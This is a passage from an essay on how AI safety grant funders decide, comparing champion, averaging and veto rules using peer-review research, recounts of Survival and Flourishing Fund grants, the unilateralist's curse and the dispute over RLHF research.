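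By either measure, novelty did badly when judged before the work was done and well when judged afterwards. An NIH renewal falls between the two, because the committee reads a new proposal but also sees what the last grant produced. Novel grants that come up for renewal have already produced papers. The table is only suggestive, because the studies cover different fields and countries, and the ERC and Swiss studies measured the novelty of applicants' past papers rather than their proposals.

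The age of an idea is another way to measure novelty. Franzoni and Veugelers report that Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) dated the ideas in biomedical papers by when their subject terms first came into use. The study found that NIH had become less inclined over several decades to fund work that built on the newest ideas, and that it favoured ideas about seven to ten years old over older and younger ones. This could be timidity or a sensible preference for ideas that other people have begun to test. It can also reflect what scientists chose to propose, since funded papers do not show what NIH turned down.

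The same preference would do far more harm in a faster-moving field. An AI safety funder who favoured seven-to-ten-year-old ideas in 2026 would back ideas from 2016 to 2019, several years before ChatGPT was released.

### Proposals that nobody submitted

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies scientific incentives, says in FQxI's *Risky Business* that researchers blame agencies for refusing to fund risky work, while agencies blame researchers for not proposing it. Funding records cannot settle the argument because they don't include proposals that researchers never wrote.

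The records give a few hints about whether caution keeps unusual scientists from applying at all. If it did, they should be scarce among applicants. The Swiss study found the reverse, and ERC applicants had published highly novel papers at about the world average rate. So unusual scientists do apply, but one who has both a bold idea and a safe idea may submit the safe one.

A survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme set up in 2020 to fund COVID-19 research quickly, suggests that many don't propose the research they most want to do. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. These changes included more ambitious programmes, new topics and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. The scientists had sought out an unusual funder, so they may have been more frustrated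 than most, and their answers don't show whether the changes would produce better results. Still, if even half that share of scientists generally would make such changes, the proposals they never submit could matter more than any of the rejections in the NIH or ERC files.

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, explain how this can happen without anybody being timid. Suppose that a result is worth as much as it changes the field's beliefs. Reviewers think a claim has probability p of being true, and the investigator thinks it has probability q. If a study proves the claim, belief rises by 1 − p. If it refutes the claim, belief falls by p. The expected change is then

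by the reviewers' estimate: p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

by the investigator's estimate: q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

If reviewers think a claim is 10% likely to be true and the investigator thinks it is 60% likely, the reviewers expect a study of it to shift their belief by 18 percentage points, because they expect it to confirm what they already think. The investigator expects the study to shift the reviewers' belief by 58 points. On an open question, where everyone is at 50%, both expect a shift of 50 points. A review panel will therefore prefer the open question, while an investigator rewarded for finished results will prefer the unlikely claim. Most scientists need both grants and publications, so they look for projects that can get both, and they may drop the unlikely claim before any panel sees it.

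The investigator's preference is better for science only if the investigator is right. If the true probability is 10%, the reviewers have ranked the projects correctly and the investigator is overconfident. Reviewing projects before the work is done therefore does the most harm when scientists know something they cannot convey in a proposal.

Their later work adds a conflict between rewarding effort and rewarding risk. Suppose a safe project succeeds 90% of the time if the scientist works hard and 20% if not, while a long shot succeeds 10% of the time with hard work and 2% without. Failure on the safe project is strong evidence of idleness, because idle scientists fail eight times as often as hard-working ones. Failure on the long shot is almost no evidence of idleness, because hard-working scientists fail 90% of the time and idle ones 98%.

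A funder who can see only results has no good rule for renewing grants. If it renews only successes, a hard worker who chooses a safe project is nine times as likely to win renewal as one who chooses a long shot. To make the long shot equally attractive, the funder would have to reward its success nine times as much, and nine in ten scientists who attempted it would get nothing. If the funder renews failures too, it also pays people who made no effort. Scientists who depend on renewal will tend to choose projects that produce visible evidence of work, even if the funder abolishes every veto.

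### How far the records apply to AI safety

The argument about private beliefs applies especially well to AI safety, because the factions disagree about basic premises. A theorist may think it 60% likely that a class of safeguards will fail on much more capable models, while most of a panel thinks it 10% likely. The panel will expect the theorist's project to confirm what it already believes. Mixed panels make this worse for every faction, since each proposal faces a majority that doubts its premise. Short grants would add the effort problem, unless the funder follows the work closely enough to recognise a good attempt that failed.

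The penalty for unknown applicants is also likely to apply in AI safety. A young researcher without a university post resembles the ERC applicants who were penalized most for having novel records. Journal rankings matter less in AI safety because much of the work appears as preprints and blog posts, so funders who want a shortcut are more likely to rely on personal reputation. That could help an unusual researcher with well-placed friends and hurt one without them.

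The case that NIH is too cautious is harder to apply to AI safety. It measures failure by how few people cite a paper, and benefit by whether a patent cites it. Neither measure would show the harm if a safety project helped a company build something dangerous. The biomedical evidence is a fair guide for a theoretical project whose worst outcome is an unread paper. But it has no bearing on the objection of the judge who gave a 1 to the imaginary $3 million project inside a frontier company.

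Losing a grant may also set researchers back more in AI safety. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite research that found an NIH grant added only about one publication over five years, partly because rejected scientists found other funding. Researchers whom Coefficient Giving rejects have fewer other funders to turn to. But because Coefficient Giving dominates the field, it also has an unusual opportunity to learn about the proposals that researchers don't submit. After making its decisions, it could ask applicants what they would have proposed if no panel were going to read it, and then fund a few of the answers at random.

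## How AI safety funders decide, and what a veto would have removed

No major AI safety funder appears to require the approval of every faction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel had no power to veto grants, although some of the fund's evaluators believed it did. Other funders that describe their methods rely on average scores, staff recommendations or the enthusiasm of individual evaluators. Some small funders publish no rule, so a private veto may exist somewhere, but consensus vetting across factions is hypothetical as a rule for the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much each of three groups of evaluators gave to each recipient, which makes it possible to estimate what such a rule would do.

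### Average scores and staff recommendations

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, decided by average score. One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the application if the average passed a funding line, which was 2.0 until November 2022 and then 2.5. The managers raised the line to 2.9 in 2023 when donations fell short. From March 2022 to March 2023, the fund funded 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of about $35,000.

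The negative half of the scale lets a manager distinguish a harmful project from a useless one, which a yes-or-no vote cannot do. It also gives a determined critic a lot of power. If one manager gives a project −5 and three others give it +5, the average is 2.5, which is above the old line of 2.0 but below the later line of 2.9. Passing the higher line would take a fourth +5. By raising the line, the shortage of money therefore moved the rule, without anyone intending it, closer to a veto.

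However, the fund did not require a minimum number of scores, and one manager said an application generally got funded if any single manager was really excited about it. In practice, the rule fell somewhere between averaging and a champion rule. The scores were also rough, because managers mainly tried to judge how likely a grant was to pass the funding threshold and scored less carefully when the answer was obvious. An exceptional project might therefore score little higher than a good one.

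The fund is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explains that other funders now make many of the grants it used to specialise in, and that the managers have other work they consider more valuable. Another reason was caution that would not show up in any voting rule. Many of the grants this manager found most exciting, including those to individuals, companies and work close to policy advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the larger charity the fund belonged to. Over time, the manager began to consider only what the charity could handle without too much trouble. Some unusual projects may have dropped out this way before anybody scored them.

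About $2.8 million of the fund's remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects. Its final grant round will be in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Another $0.9 million will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, which runs both, wants the new fund to pay for early-stage work quickly and tolerate failure.

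At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates a proposal and writes a recommendation that senior staff then approve or reject. Because a project needs a yes at every level, this process is closer to a unanimity rule than the Long-Term Future Fund's averages were. But the people at each level work for the same organisation and share much of its strategy, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether rival camps would agree. The investigator is also partly an advocate, who has to persuade senior colleagues who have less time and know less about the subject.

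Staff can also change a proposal that they would otherwise reject. They might ask for a different budget, make the second half of a grant depend on early results, or suggest that the applicant hire someone with a skill the team lacks. And they solicit projects that nobody has proposed, as in Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders to start ambitious safety initiatives. A former grantmaker there remembers plausible proposals that the organisation rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them. A more permissive voting rule would have helped those applicants only if it also saved reviewers' time.

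### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process to distribute money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Applicants usually need a Speculation Grant before they are evaluated. This is an early payment approved by people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust. A recommender can also add an application directly, but the fund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Applications that fail at this stage do not appear in the published tables.

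Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who served as a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, has described how the next steps worked in 2021. Each recommender drew a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how steeply the value fell in between. They also drew a curve for saving the money for a later round. Recommenders investigated applicants, discussed their disagreements in several long meetings and revised their curves until a deadline.

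Tallinn and the other funders decided how much money each recommender would direct. In 2021 the largest amount was about twice the smallest. A program then went through the recommenders in turn, giving $1,000 of each one's money to the applicant where that recommender's curves showed it would add the most value, given what the applicant had already received. It repeated this until the money ran out.

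Suppose two recommenders each have $5,000 to divide between the company project and the dataset, and they take turns allocating $1,000. One supports the company project and values its first $1,000 at 10 and each further $1,000 at one less. The other wants to halt frontier development and values the company project at zero. Both value the dataset's first $1,000 at 6 and each further $1,000 at one less. On the first turn, the supporter chooses the company project because 10 is more than 6, and the other recommender chooses the dataset. On the second turn, the supporter values the next $1,000 at 9 for the company project and 5 for the dataset, and chooses the company project again. After five turns each, the supporter has given $5,000 to the company project and the other recommender has given $5,000 to the dataset.

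The company project gets its money even though one recommender thinks it is harmful. That recommender could not reduce the grant, because the 2021 version did not allow negative values. Mowshowitz later suggested adding them. The recommender who supported the company project gave nothing to the dataset, despite valuing it as highly as the recommender who funded it did. A published table would show a zero both for the objection to the company project and for the supporter's decision on the dataset, which somebody else had already funded.

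Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the process favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. This is close to a champion rule, except that a champion must spend part of a limited budget. Backing a poor project leaves a recommender less money for good ones, which discourages the careless approvals that are possible when a yes vote uses no budget.

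Since 2024 the fund has divided twelve recommenders among three tracks with separate budgets. Six serve on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. Freedom Track recommenders look for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and Fairness Track recommenders look for ways AI could empower disadvantaged people. All recommenders can fund any eligible application. The tracks match the safety factions only loosely. The Fairness Track is closest to the camp that studies present harms, while the Main Track has included people with quite different views of the danger.

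The fund also simulates a thirteenth recommender by averaging the twelve recommenders' curves. This simulated recommender accounted for $1.7 million in 2024 and $3.6 million in 2025, about a tenth of the money in each round.

The fund expected to announce its 2026 Main, Freedom and Fairness recommendations in September, and its recommendations for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement by the end of November. It planned to distribute $20–40 million in all. The recount below covers 2024 and 2025.

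Lightcone Commons, a platform built by people who helped develop the S-process, is spreading the same approach beyond this fund. Any donor can choose which evaluators to follow, and evaluators can recommend an organisation without anyone else's agreement, even if it never applied. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's final money should pass through the platform's first round, whose other participants include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one gives $9 million and the other $1 million, they pay $90,000 and $10,000 towards a $100,000 project. This gives donors less reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Such waiting may explain some of the zeros in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables.

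### The 2024 and 2025 grants under other rules

In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million for 88 recipients. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 recipients and $19.01 million. If any money from a track counts as that track's approval, these are the recipients that would have survived under different rules, with the full amounts recommended for them:

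| Condition for keeping the grant | 2025 recipients | 2025 money | 2024 recipients | 2024 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one track gave money | 88 | $34.3m (100%) | 77 | $18.8m (99%) |
| At least two tracks gave money | 55 | $28.9m (84%) | 23 | $8.9m (47%) |
| Main and Freedom both gave money | 46 | $25.9m (75%) | 21 | $8.6m (45%) |
| All three tracks gave money | 9 | $4.3m (12%) | 3 | $2.0m (10%) |
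| The averaged recommender gave money | 31 | $17.6m (51%) | 43 | $12.5m (66%) |
| No asterisk for public disendorsement | 86 | $33.6m (98%) | 79 | $18.9m (99%) |

Requiring money from all three tracks would have removed 79 recipients and about $30 million in 2025. All eight recipients with recommendations of more than $1 million would have lost them. The largest was $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The rule would also have removed the seven recipients that work most clearly on agent foundations, whose recommendations totaled $1.7 million. Averaging would have restricted this theoretical work much less than required approval, since the averaged recommender gave something to all seven, though only about $340,000 in total.

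The three-track result depends heavily on the Fairness Track, which gave $1.8 million to 21 recipients. When every track must approve, the track that supports the fewest recipients limits how many can pass, so no more than 21 could have passed. If the Fairness Track's approval had not been required, 46 recipients would have passed, and those 46 received three quarters of the money.

Agreement between the other two tracks also depended on their budgets. The Main and Freedom Tracks had 21 recipients in common in 2024 and 46 in 2025. Over the same period, the Freedom Track's total rose from $3.3 million to $14.0 million, far above the $2–4 million the fund had expected. The recommenders and applicants changed too, so the budget may not explain the whole increase in overlap. But a track with four times as much money can support many projects it would previously have left to others.

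Even when several tracks funded the same recipient, one usually gave most of the money. In 2025, 83% of the three tracks' combined money came from whichever track gave each recipient the most. The Civic AI Security Program passes the three-track test because $5,000 of its $600,000 came from the Fairness Track. If the test had required at least $50,000 from each track, no recipient would have passed.

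### What a zero means

Individual recipients from 2025 show how differently the tracks could treat a project:

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Averaged recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
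| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Ovelle Bio | $559,000 | $0 | $0 | $108,000 | $667,000 |
| MATS Research | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, may not be as clear a case as it looks of a project that one camp loved and the others rejected. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, were two of the six Main Track recommenders. In 2021 the fund barred recommenders from funding organisations with which they had a conflict of interest. If it kept that rule, the Main Track's $46,000 came from at most four people. The averaged recommender's zero is also hard to interpret, because the Freedom Track had recommended $1.6 million and more money may no longer have seemed valuable.

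Most of the institute's recommendation was also conditional. About $1.4 million was a pledge to match outside donations, so the institute could collect the full amount only if outside donors gave enough. Such pledges made up $9.7 million of the 2025 total. They give outside donors some influence over how much a recipient gets, but no single donor can block a pledge.

In both years, MATS, which trains new safety researchers, received money from only one of the three tracks, the Main Track. Coefficient Giving first funded it in 2019, and the programme reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. It seems unlikely that everyone on the other two tracks objected to it in both years. They may have expected the Main Track or Coefficient Giving to fund it, or preferred smaller organisations with fewer other supporters.

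The 2024 table gives firmer evidence that a zero is not always an objection. History Lab, Pour Demain and The Future Society received nothing from any track but got $27,000, $70,000 and $97,000 from the averaged recommender. An average can be positive only if at least one recommender valued the project, so someone thought each organisation worth funding but spent their own budget elsewhere.

The averaged recommender's largest recommendation that year, $119,000, went to the AI Objectives Institute, which received nothing from the Main or Freedom Tracks. Either some of those tracks' nine members valued it without funding it, or the Fairness Track valued it highly enough to raise the average by itself. The published totals don't show the recommenders' curves, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

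An organisation could also pass the three-track test almost by chance. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, passed in 2024 because $8,000 of its $1.1 million came from the Freedom Track and $10,000 from the Fairness Track. It failed in 2025, when it received $565,000 but nothing from the Fairness Track. Only FAR AI, which does technical safety research, and Tarbell, which trains and supports journalists who cover AI, passed in both years.

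Recommenders would probably have behaved differently if each project had needed every track's approval. Piezunka and Schilke's participants voted yes more often when the rule made approval harder, and recommenders could do the same by making token grants. The Fairness Track gave one organisation $1,000. Giving the same amount to each of the 67 recipients it did not fund would have cost $67,000, less than 4% of what it spent. The recount therefore probably exaggerates how many projects an approval rule would remove if recommenders knew about it in advance, unless the Fairness Track's members objected to most of those 67 recipients.

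Some evidence suggests that support did not follow the track labels closely. In 2025, applications flagged only for the Fairness Track received $3.6 million, twice what that track's recommenders gave to all applicants combined, so at least half of that money must have come from the other tracks or the averaged recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund noted that recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions became less meaningful.

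The recount also cannot show how much good a veto would have prevented. It measures only how much of the existing portfolio a veto would have replaced. The tables contain no data on what the grants achieved, and a large grant may mean only that an organisation could use a lot of money. Some recipients do not work mainly on AI, such as SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. The fund could also have spent the $30 million on other projects, including applicants that appear in neither table because no recommender gave them anything.

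### Required approval and a right to block

Blocking the grants that recommenders publicly objected to would have removed much less money than requiring every track to contribute. In the 2025 table, one asterisk means that a recommender wished to disendorse a recommendation publicly, and two mean that at least two did. Only Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology have asterisks. Blocking those grants would have removed $0.7 million, or 2% of the total recommended, while requiring every track to give money would have removed 88%. In the 2024 table, only the Charter Cities Institute, which received $119,000, has asterisks. If they meant the same that year, objections would have removed less than 1% of the money.

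Ovelle Bio has two asterisks, yet the averaged recommender gave it $108,000. When objections are averaged in as zeros, a project can therefore be funded even though at least two of twelve people publicly reject it. On the Long-Term Future Fund's scale, those two could have given it −5, which would have made its average at most 3.3 even if the other ten had given it +5.

But public disendorsements understate how often people would use a right to block. A recommender who publicly criticises a small organisation may make enemies in a small field, and three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 remained anonymous. Private criticism also influences recommenders before any disendorsement is published. Mowshowitz recalls several organisations that some recommenders initially wanted to fund and others considered harmful, and many of these organisations received nothing. Recommenders could ignore such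 objections, but they often took them into account to be cooperative.

Mowshowitz's round also came close to testing a formal veto. That round, the second of 2021, distributed $9.6 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. At first, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list, although the recipient would still get the money. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to use this power against one organisation, and against two others if they had been about to receive money. The recommenders unanimously gave up the power because they wanted the list to be complete and worried that not using it would look like endorsing every grant.

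As a rough estimate from this case, if each of the twelve recommenders in 2025 had blocked one recipient, and no two had chosen the same one, a veto would have removed 12 of the 88. That is six times the number inferred from the asterisks but far fewer than the 79 that the three-track rule would have removed. The estimate rests on one person's recollection of keeping a grant off a list. People might block grants less often than that, because blocking is more serious, or more often, because it would actually stop a project they thought dangerous.

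The recommenders' reason for giving up their power suggests that a veto could come to block more projects over time. If people treat silence as approval, a judge who does not understand a project, or merely dislikes it, has a reason to veto it. In the extreme, the veto would block nearly as many projects as requiring everyone's approval. Keeping individual vetoes confidential would help, as would requiring judges who use them to explain what harm the project could do.

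### Caution without a veto

Mowshowitz's account suggests that applicants to the S-process in 2021 had good reason to look safe, even though the process needs only one enthusiastic recommender. Applicants did better if they had an easily understood story about their impact, a record of competent work and a project that fitted a familiar category. It also helped to know insiders and to avoid associations that made people uncomfortable or any obvious way of causing harm. A vague concern about an applicant's competence could greatly reduce their chances.

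Lack of time was one cause. The recommenders had other jobs and many organisations to consider, and usually only one of them investigated an applicant in depth, often for just a few hours. They therefore relied on reputations and earlier impressions. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants on very little evidence, but recommenders needed more time to understand an unfamiliar applicant with a strange idea. Requiring only one supporter does not help such applicants much if no recommender has time to look at them.

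The unusual abundance of money also mattered. Each recommender, acting alone, would have returned a substantial part of the $9.6 million. The group came close to spending it all only by combining the projects that each person thought worthwhile. Most applicants therefore just had to persuade one recommender that funding them was better than saving the money, which was easier for a solid project with no apparent dangers than for a long shot with an obvious flaw. By contrast, the champion rule in Malenko and colleagues' model accepts only 1% of proposals, so a champion has to think a project exceptional.

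This is one participant's account, and Mowshowitz was already a severe critic of the effective altruism movement, to which many applicants and recommenders had ties. The fund has since added the separate tracks and the averaged recommender. But Braun (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, arguing that job and funding incentives still discourage ambitious safety research and thanking researchers whose ambitious projects failed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that it depends on the project. Shlegeris was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, but thought that attempts to understand the inner workings of models had probably hurt the field by occupying people who could have done something better. Both comments are opinions, and neither measures how funders treat ambitious proposals.

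The way recommenders entered their valuations could also have worked against exceptional projects. Mowshowitz thought that honest estimates of impact would differ by orders of magnitude between organisations, but nobody entered numbers that far apart. Recommenders mostly ranked the applicants and chose numbers that looked reasonable. Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar for one project is worth 100 times as much as the first dollar for another, and that the value of each additional dollar for the better project falls steadily to zero at $1 million. If the recommender enters starting values of 600 and 6, the program gives the better project $990,000 before it gives the other anything. With starting values of 10 and 6, the better project gets only $400,000 first.

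## When a veto prevents harm

A failed drug study usually wastes only the money spent on it, but a safety project can leave the world worse off than if nobody had funded it. It may speed up AI capabilities by showing companies how to make models more useful, or publish findings that help someone build a weapon. A test that misses a dangerous behaviour can reassure a regulator who would otherwise have delayed a model's release. A clumsy campaign for an unenforceable law can turn legislators against a better proposal a year later. The size of the grant doesn't limit any of these losses, so the venture capital argument for a champion rule applies poorly here.

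Part of the strongest case for consensus is also that wrongly refusing a project is easier to correct than wrongly funding one. A funder can support a refused project the next year, but nobody can recall a published method. A year's delay is a serious loss when AI is advancing quickly. But if a project could do large and permanent damage, one informed person's objection may be enough reason to stop it, even if this means losing many opportunities.

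### The unilateralist's curse

Separate funders already operate something like a champion rule, because an applicant needs only one of them to say yes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this produces too many harmful projects even if every funder is unbiased and cares only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

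In the model, a project has a true value V, and each of N funders sees V plus an independent error. A funder who sees a value above zero pays for the project. If each funder wrongly approves a harmful project with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder then approves the project 16% of the time, but at least one of five funders approves it 58% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, the chance that at least one of the five approves it rises to 84%.

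People are likely to make large errors when estimating the worst dangers. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that people have little data on rare disasters and must rely on models, which produce very different estimates. Armstrong thinks the curse matters much less where later checks catch mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because drug trials exist to find such problems. Future AI, by contrast, is Armstrong's example of a new, under-regulated technology that could cause a disaster.

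Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. Funders can share their evidence before deciding, although this takes time, may spread dangerous information and often leaves them disagreeing. They can also allow for the curse by asking how good a project would be if their own estimate were the highest. In one version of the model, a lone funder should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two funders and 1 for each of four. Finally, funders can defer to the group by following existing institutions, holding a majority vote or imagining how one would go. The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." In the five-person model, a majority vote does almost as well as knowing the project's true value.

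None of these remedies is a unanimity rule. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the same problem in reverse, because the person with the lowest estimate of a project's benefit then decides, and the group rejects too many good projects. Armstrong therefore advises people who can each block a project to raise their estimates, much as strategic judges vote yes despite private doubts.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule of deference. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people able to leak them. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that other pressures to conform may have offset the curse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* answers that those pressures still exist, and that anyone urging restraint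 should argue from specific harms. A commenter on that essay adds that the model requires shared values. If the judge who wants a halt and the supporter of the company project want different things, the supporter may say yes without overestimating the project's value.

### Five funders and the break-even point

Suppose five funders judge projects independently. Each wrongly approves a harmful project with probability 0.1 and approves a good one with probability 0.6. The table shows how outcomes change with the number of approvals the field requires. B, the expected benefit at stake, is the chance that a proposal is good times the gain from funding it. H, the expected harm, is the chance that it is harmful times the damage from funding it.

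| Approvals needed | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Best rule when H/B is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (champion) | 99% | 41% | below 0.23 |
| 2 | 91% | 8% | 0.23 to 3.2 |
| 3 (majority) | 68% | 0.9% | 3.2 to 43 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.05% | 43 to 576 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 8% | 0.001% | above 576 |

The average value of a proposal under the two extreme rules is

champion rule: 0.990B − 0.410H

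unanimity: 0.078B − 0.00001H

Unanimity is better if the harm it prevents, 0.410H, exceeds the benefit it gives up, 0.912B, which happens when H is more than about 2.2B. If the pool holds ten good projects for every harmful one, unanimity is better only if a harmful project does more than about 22 times as much harm as a good one does good.

Harm on that scale is easy to imagine, and even the curse model can produce a ratio above 2.2. In that model, approval probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 correspond to projects worth −1.28 and 0.25, so a pool with equal numbers of each would have an H of about 5B. The champion rule would then lose an average of 1.06B per proposal, while unanimity would gain 0.08B.

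But a majority rule would gain 0.64B. The champion rule is easy to beat, and in this example unanimity is the best of the five rules only if expected harm is more than 576 times expected benefit. The judges in the earlier five-judge table approved bad projects three times as often, so unanimity became the best rule there at a ratio of only 12.7. A funder that trusts its judges to recognise harm therefore has less reason to require unanimity.

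A veto inside one fund also prevents little harm if the applicant can apply elsewhere. Suppose four of the five funders require unanimity among themselves and the fifth keeps deciding alone. Then 10% of harmful projects and 65% of good ones get funded, almost the same as if the fifth funder made every decision.

### When the funders think alike

Funders in a small field probably don't judge fully independently. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that an apparent majority may consist of people who all took their opinion from one guru. Suppose that half the time all five funders rely on the same analysis and reach the same verdict, and that otherwise they judge independently. The five would then fund 79% of good projects and 25% of harmful ones under the champion rule, and 34% of good projects and 5% of harmful ones under unanimity.

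The break-even point is still 2.2 because shared verdicts lead to the same decision under either rule, which halves both differences. But unanimity now protects far less, letting through one harmful project in 20 instead of one in 100,000. If H is more than about 12 times B, the funder would do better to approve nothing than to use any voting threshold.

If the funders share blind spots about harmful projects but judge good ones independently, the break-even point doubles to about 4.5, because extra votes add less protection. If they share opinions only about good projects, it falls to 1.1. A funder who wants a veto to prevent harm therefore needs judges with different blind spots.

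### The dispute over training from human feedback

Safety researchers have argued for years about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more harm than good. RLHF trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare its responses. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends the work in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

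Christiano argues that researchers could not study where this simple approach fails until someone had made it work. More ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge answers that are too hard for them to judge alone, use much of the same machinery. Christiano also expected others to develop RLHF eventually, and his work on it and on early language models had, by what he called a wild guess, made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

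Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF had made ChatGPT possible. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have produced nearly the same product, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good the underlying models were.

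The evidence on this point is mixed. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one with more than 100 times as many parameters that had learned only from examples. But OpenAI had trained the small model to please such raters, and Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, later accepted that this could greatly exaggerate the advantage. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But he was comparing RLHF with raw models, not with Christiano's alternative. Microsoft's Bing chatbot apparently launched without RLHF and behaved erratically, which supports Habryka unless the cause was poor training data.

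Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing once they put numbers on their claims. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion in 2023, and Christiano was then willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion. Christiano thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF.

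Neither estimate shows whether the work was harmful overall. When another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that the work was neutral at best, Christiano answered that any harm must be weighed against the benefits. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied similarly to Ngo. Marks accepts that alignment research has often made AI more commercially valuable, but thinks current systems could have been much more dangerous without it. Ngo objects that researchers at AI companies used hard-to-check claims about what would otherwise have happened to justify work they already wanted to do, though he does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad. His objection is a good reason to distrust applicants' own estimates of harm, but a judge with a veto can make claims that are just as hard to check.

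It is also unclear who would have used a veto in 2017, when objecting required predicting a product five years away. According to comments on Ngo's post, even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, praised a later OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback for measuring how hard one could push the method before it broke down. Ngo called this surprising evidence that the research may have been a reasonable bet at the time.

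A veto today would probably block many more projects. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that the field should avoid alignment research with some chance of advancing capabilities. Some of the rest were presumably undecided, but if only one researcher in ten would block such work, a randomly chosen panel of five would include at least one of them 41% of the time.

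### A right to block only for stated harms

A narrower rule would let a judge block a project for a specific harm but not for being useless, overpriced or based on a mistaken theory. A project would still need one supporter. The theorist who expects the company project to achieve nothing could not block it, and the judge who wants a halt would have to explain what harm the project would do.

A veto is most useful when only one judge can see the danger. Suppose a biosecurity specialist sees that a proposed experiment would reveal how to make a virus more contagious, while the other four judges see an ordinary good project and each approve it with probability 0.6. A majority vote would fund the project 48% of the time over the specialist's objection, while a veto would always stop it. If the specialist can persuade the others, a majority vote will stop it too, so a veto matters most when the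 other judges cannot assess the evidence or when it is too dangerous to share with them.

The objector should at least have to describe how the project would cause the harm and who would act differently because of it. They should also estimate what would happen without the grant, since refusing work that a company will do next month anyway prevents very little. The rest of the evidence depends on the kind of harm:

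| Claimed harm | What the objector should show |
|---|---|
| Faster AI capabilities | Which ability would improve, and how much sooner than otherwise |
| Dangerous knowledge | What a malicious reader could do that existing publications don't already allow |
| False reassurance | Whose decision would rely on the result, and what the result would miss |
| A spoiled policy opening | Which decision is at risk, and why a later attempt would be harder |

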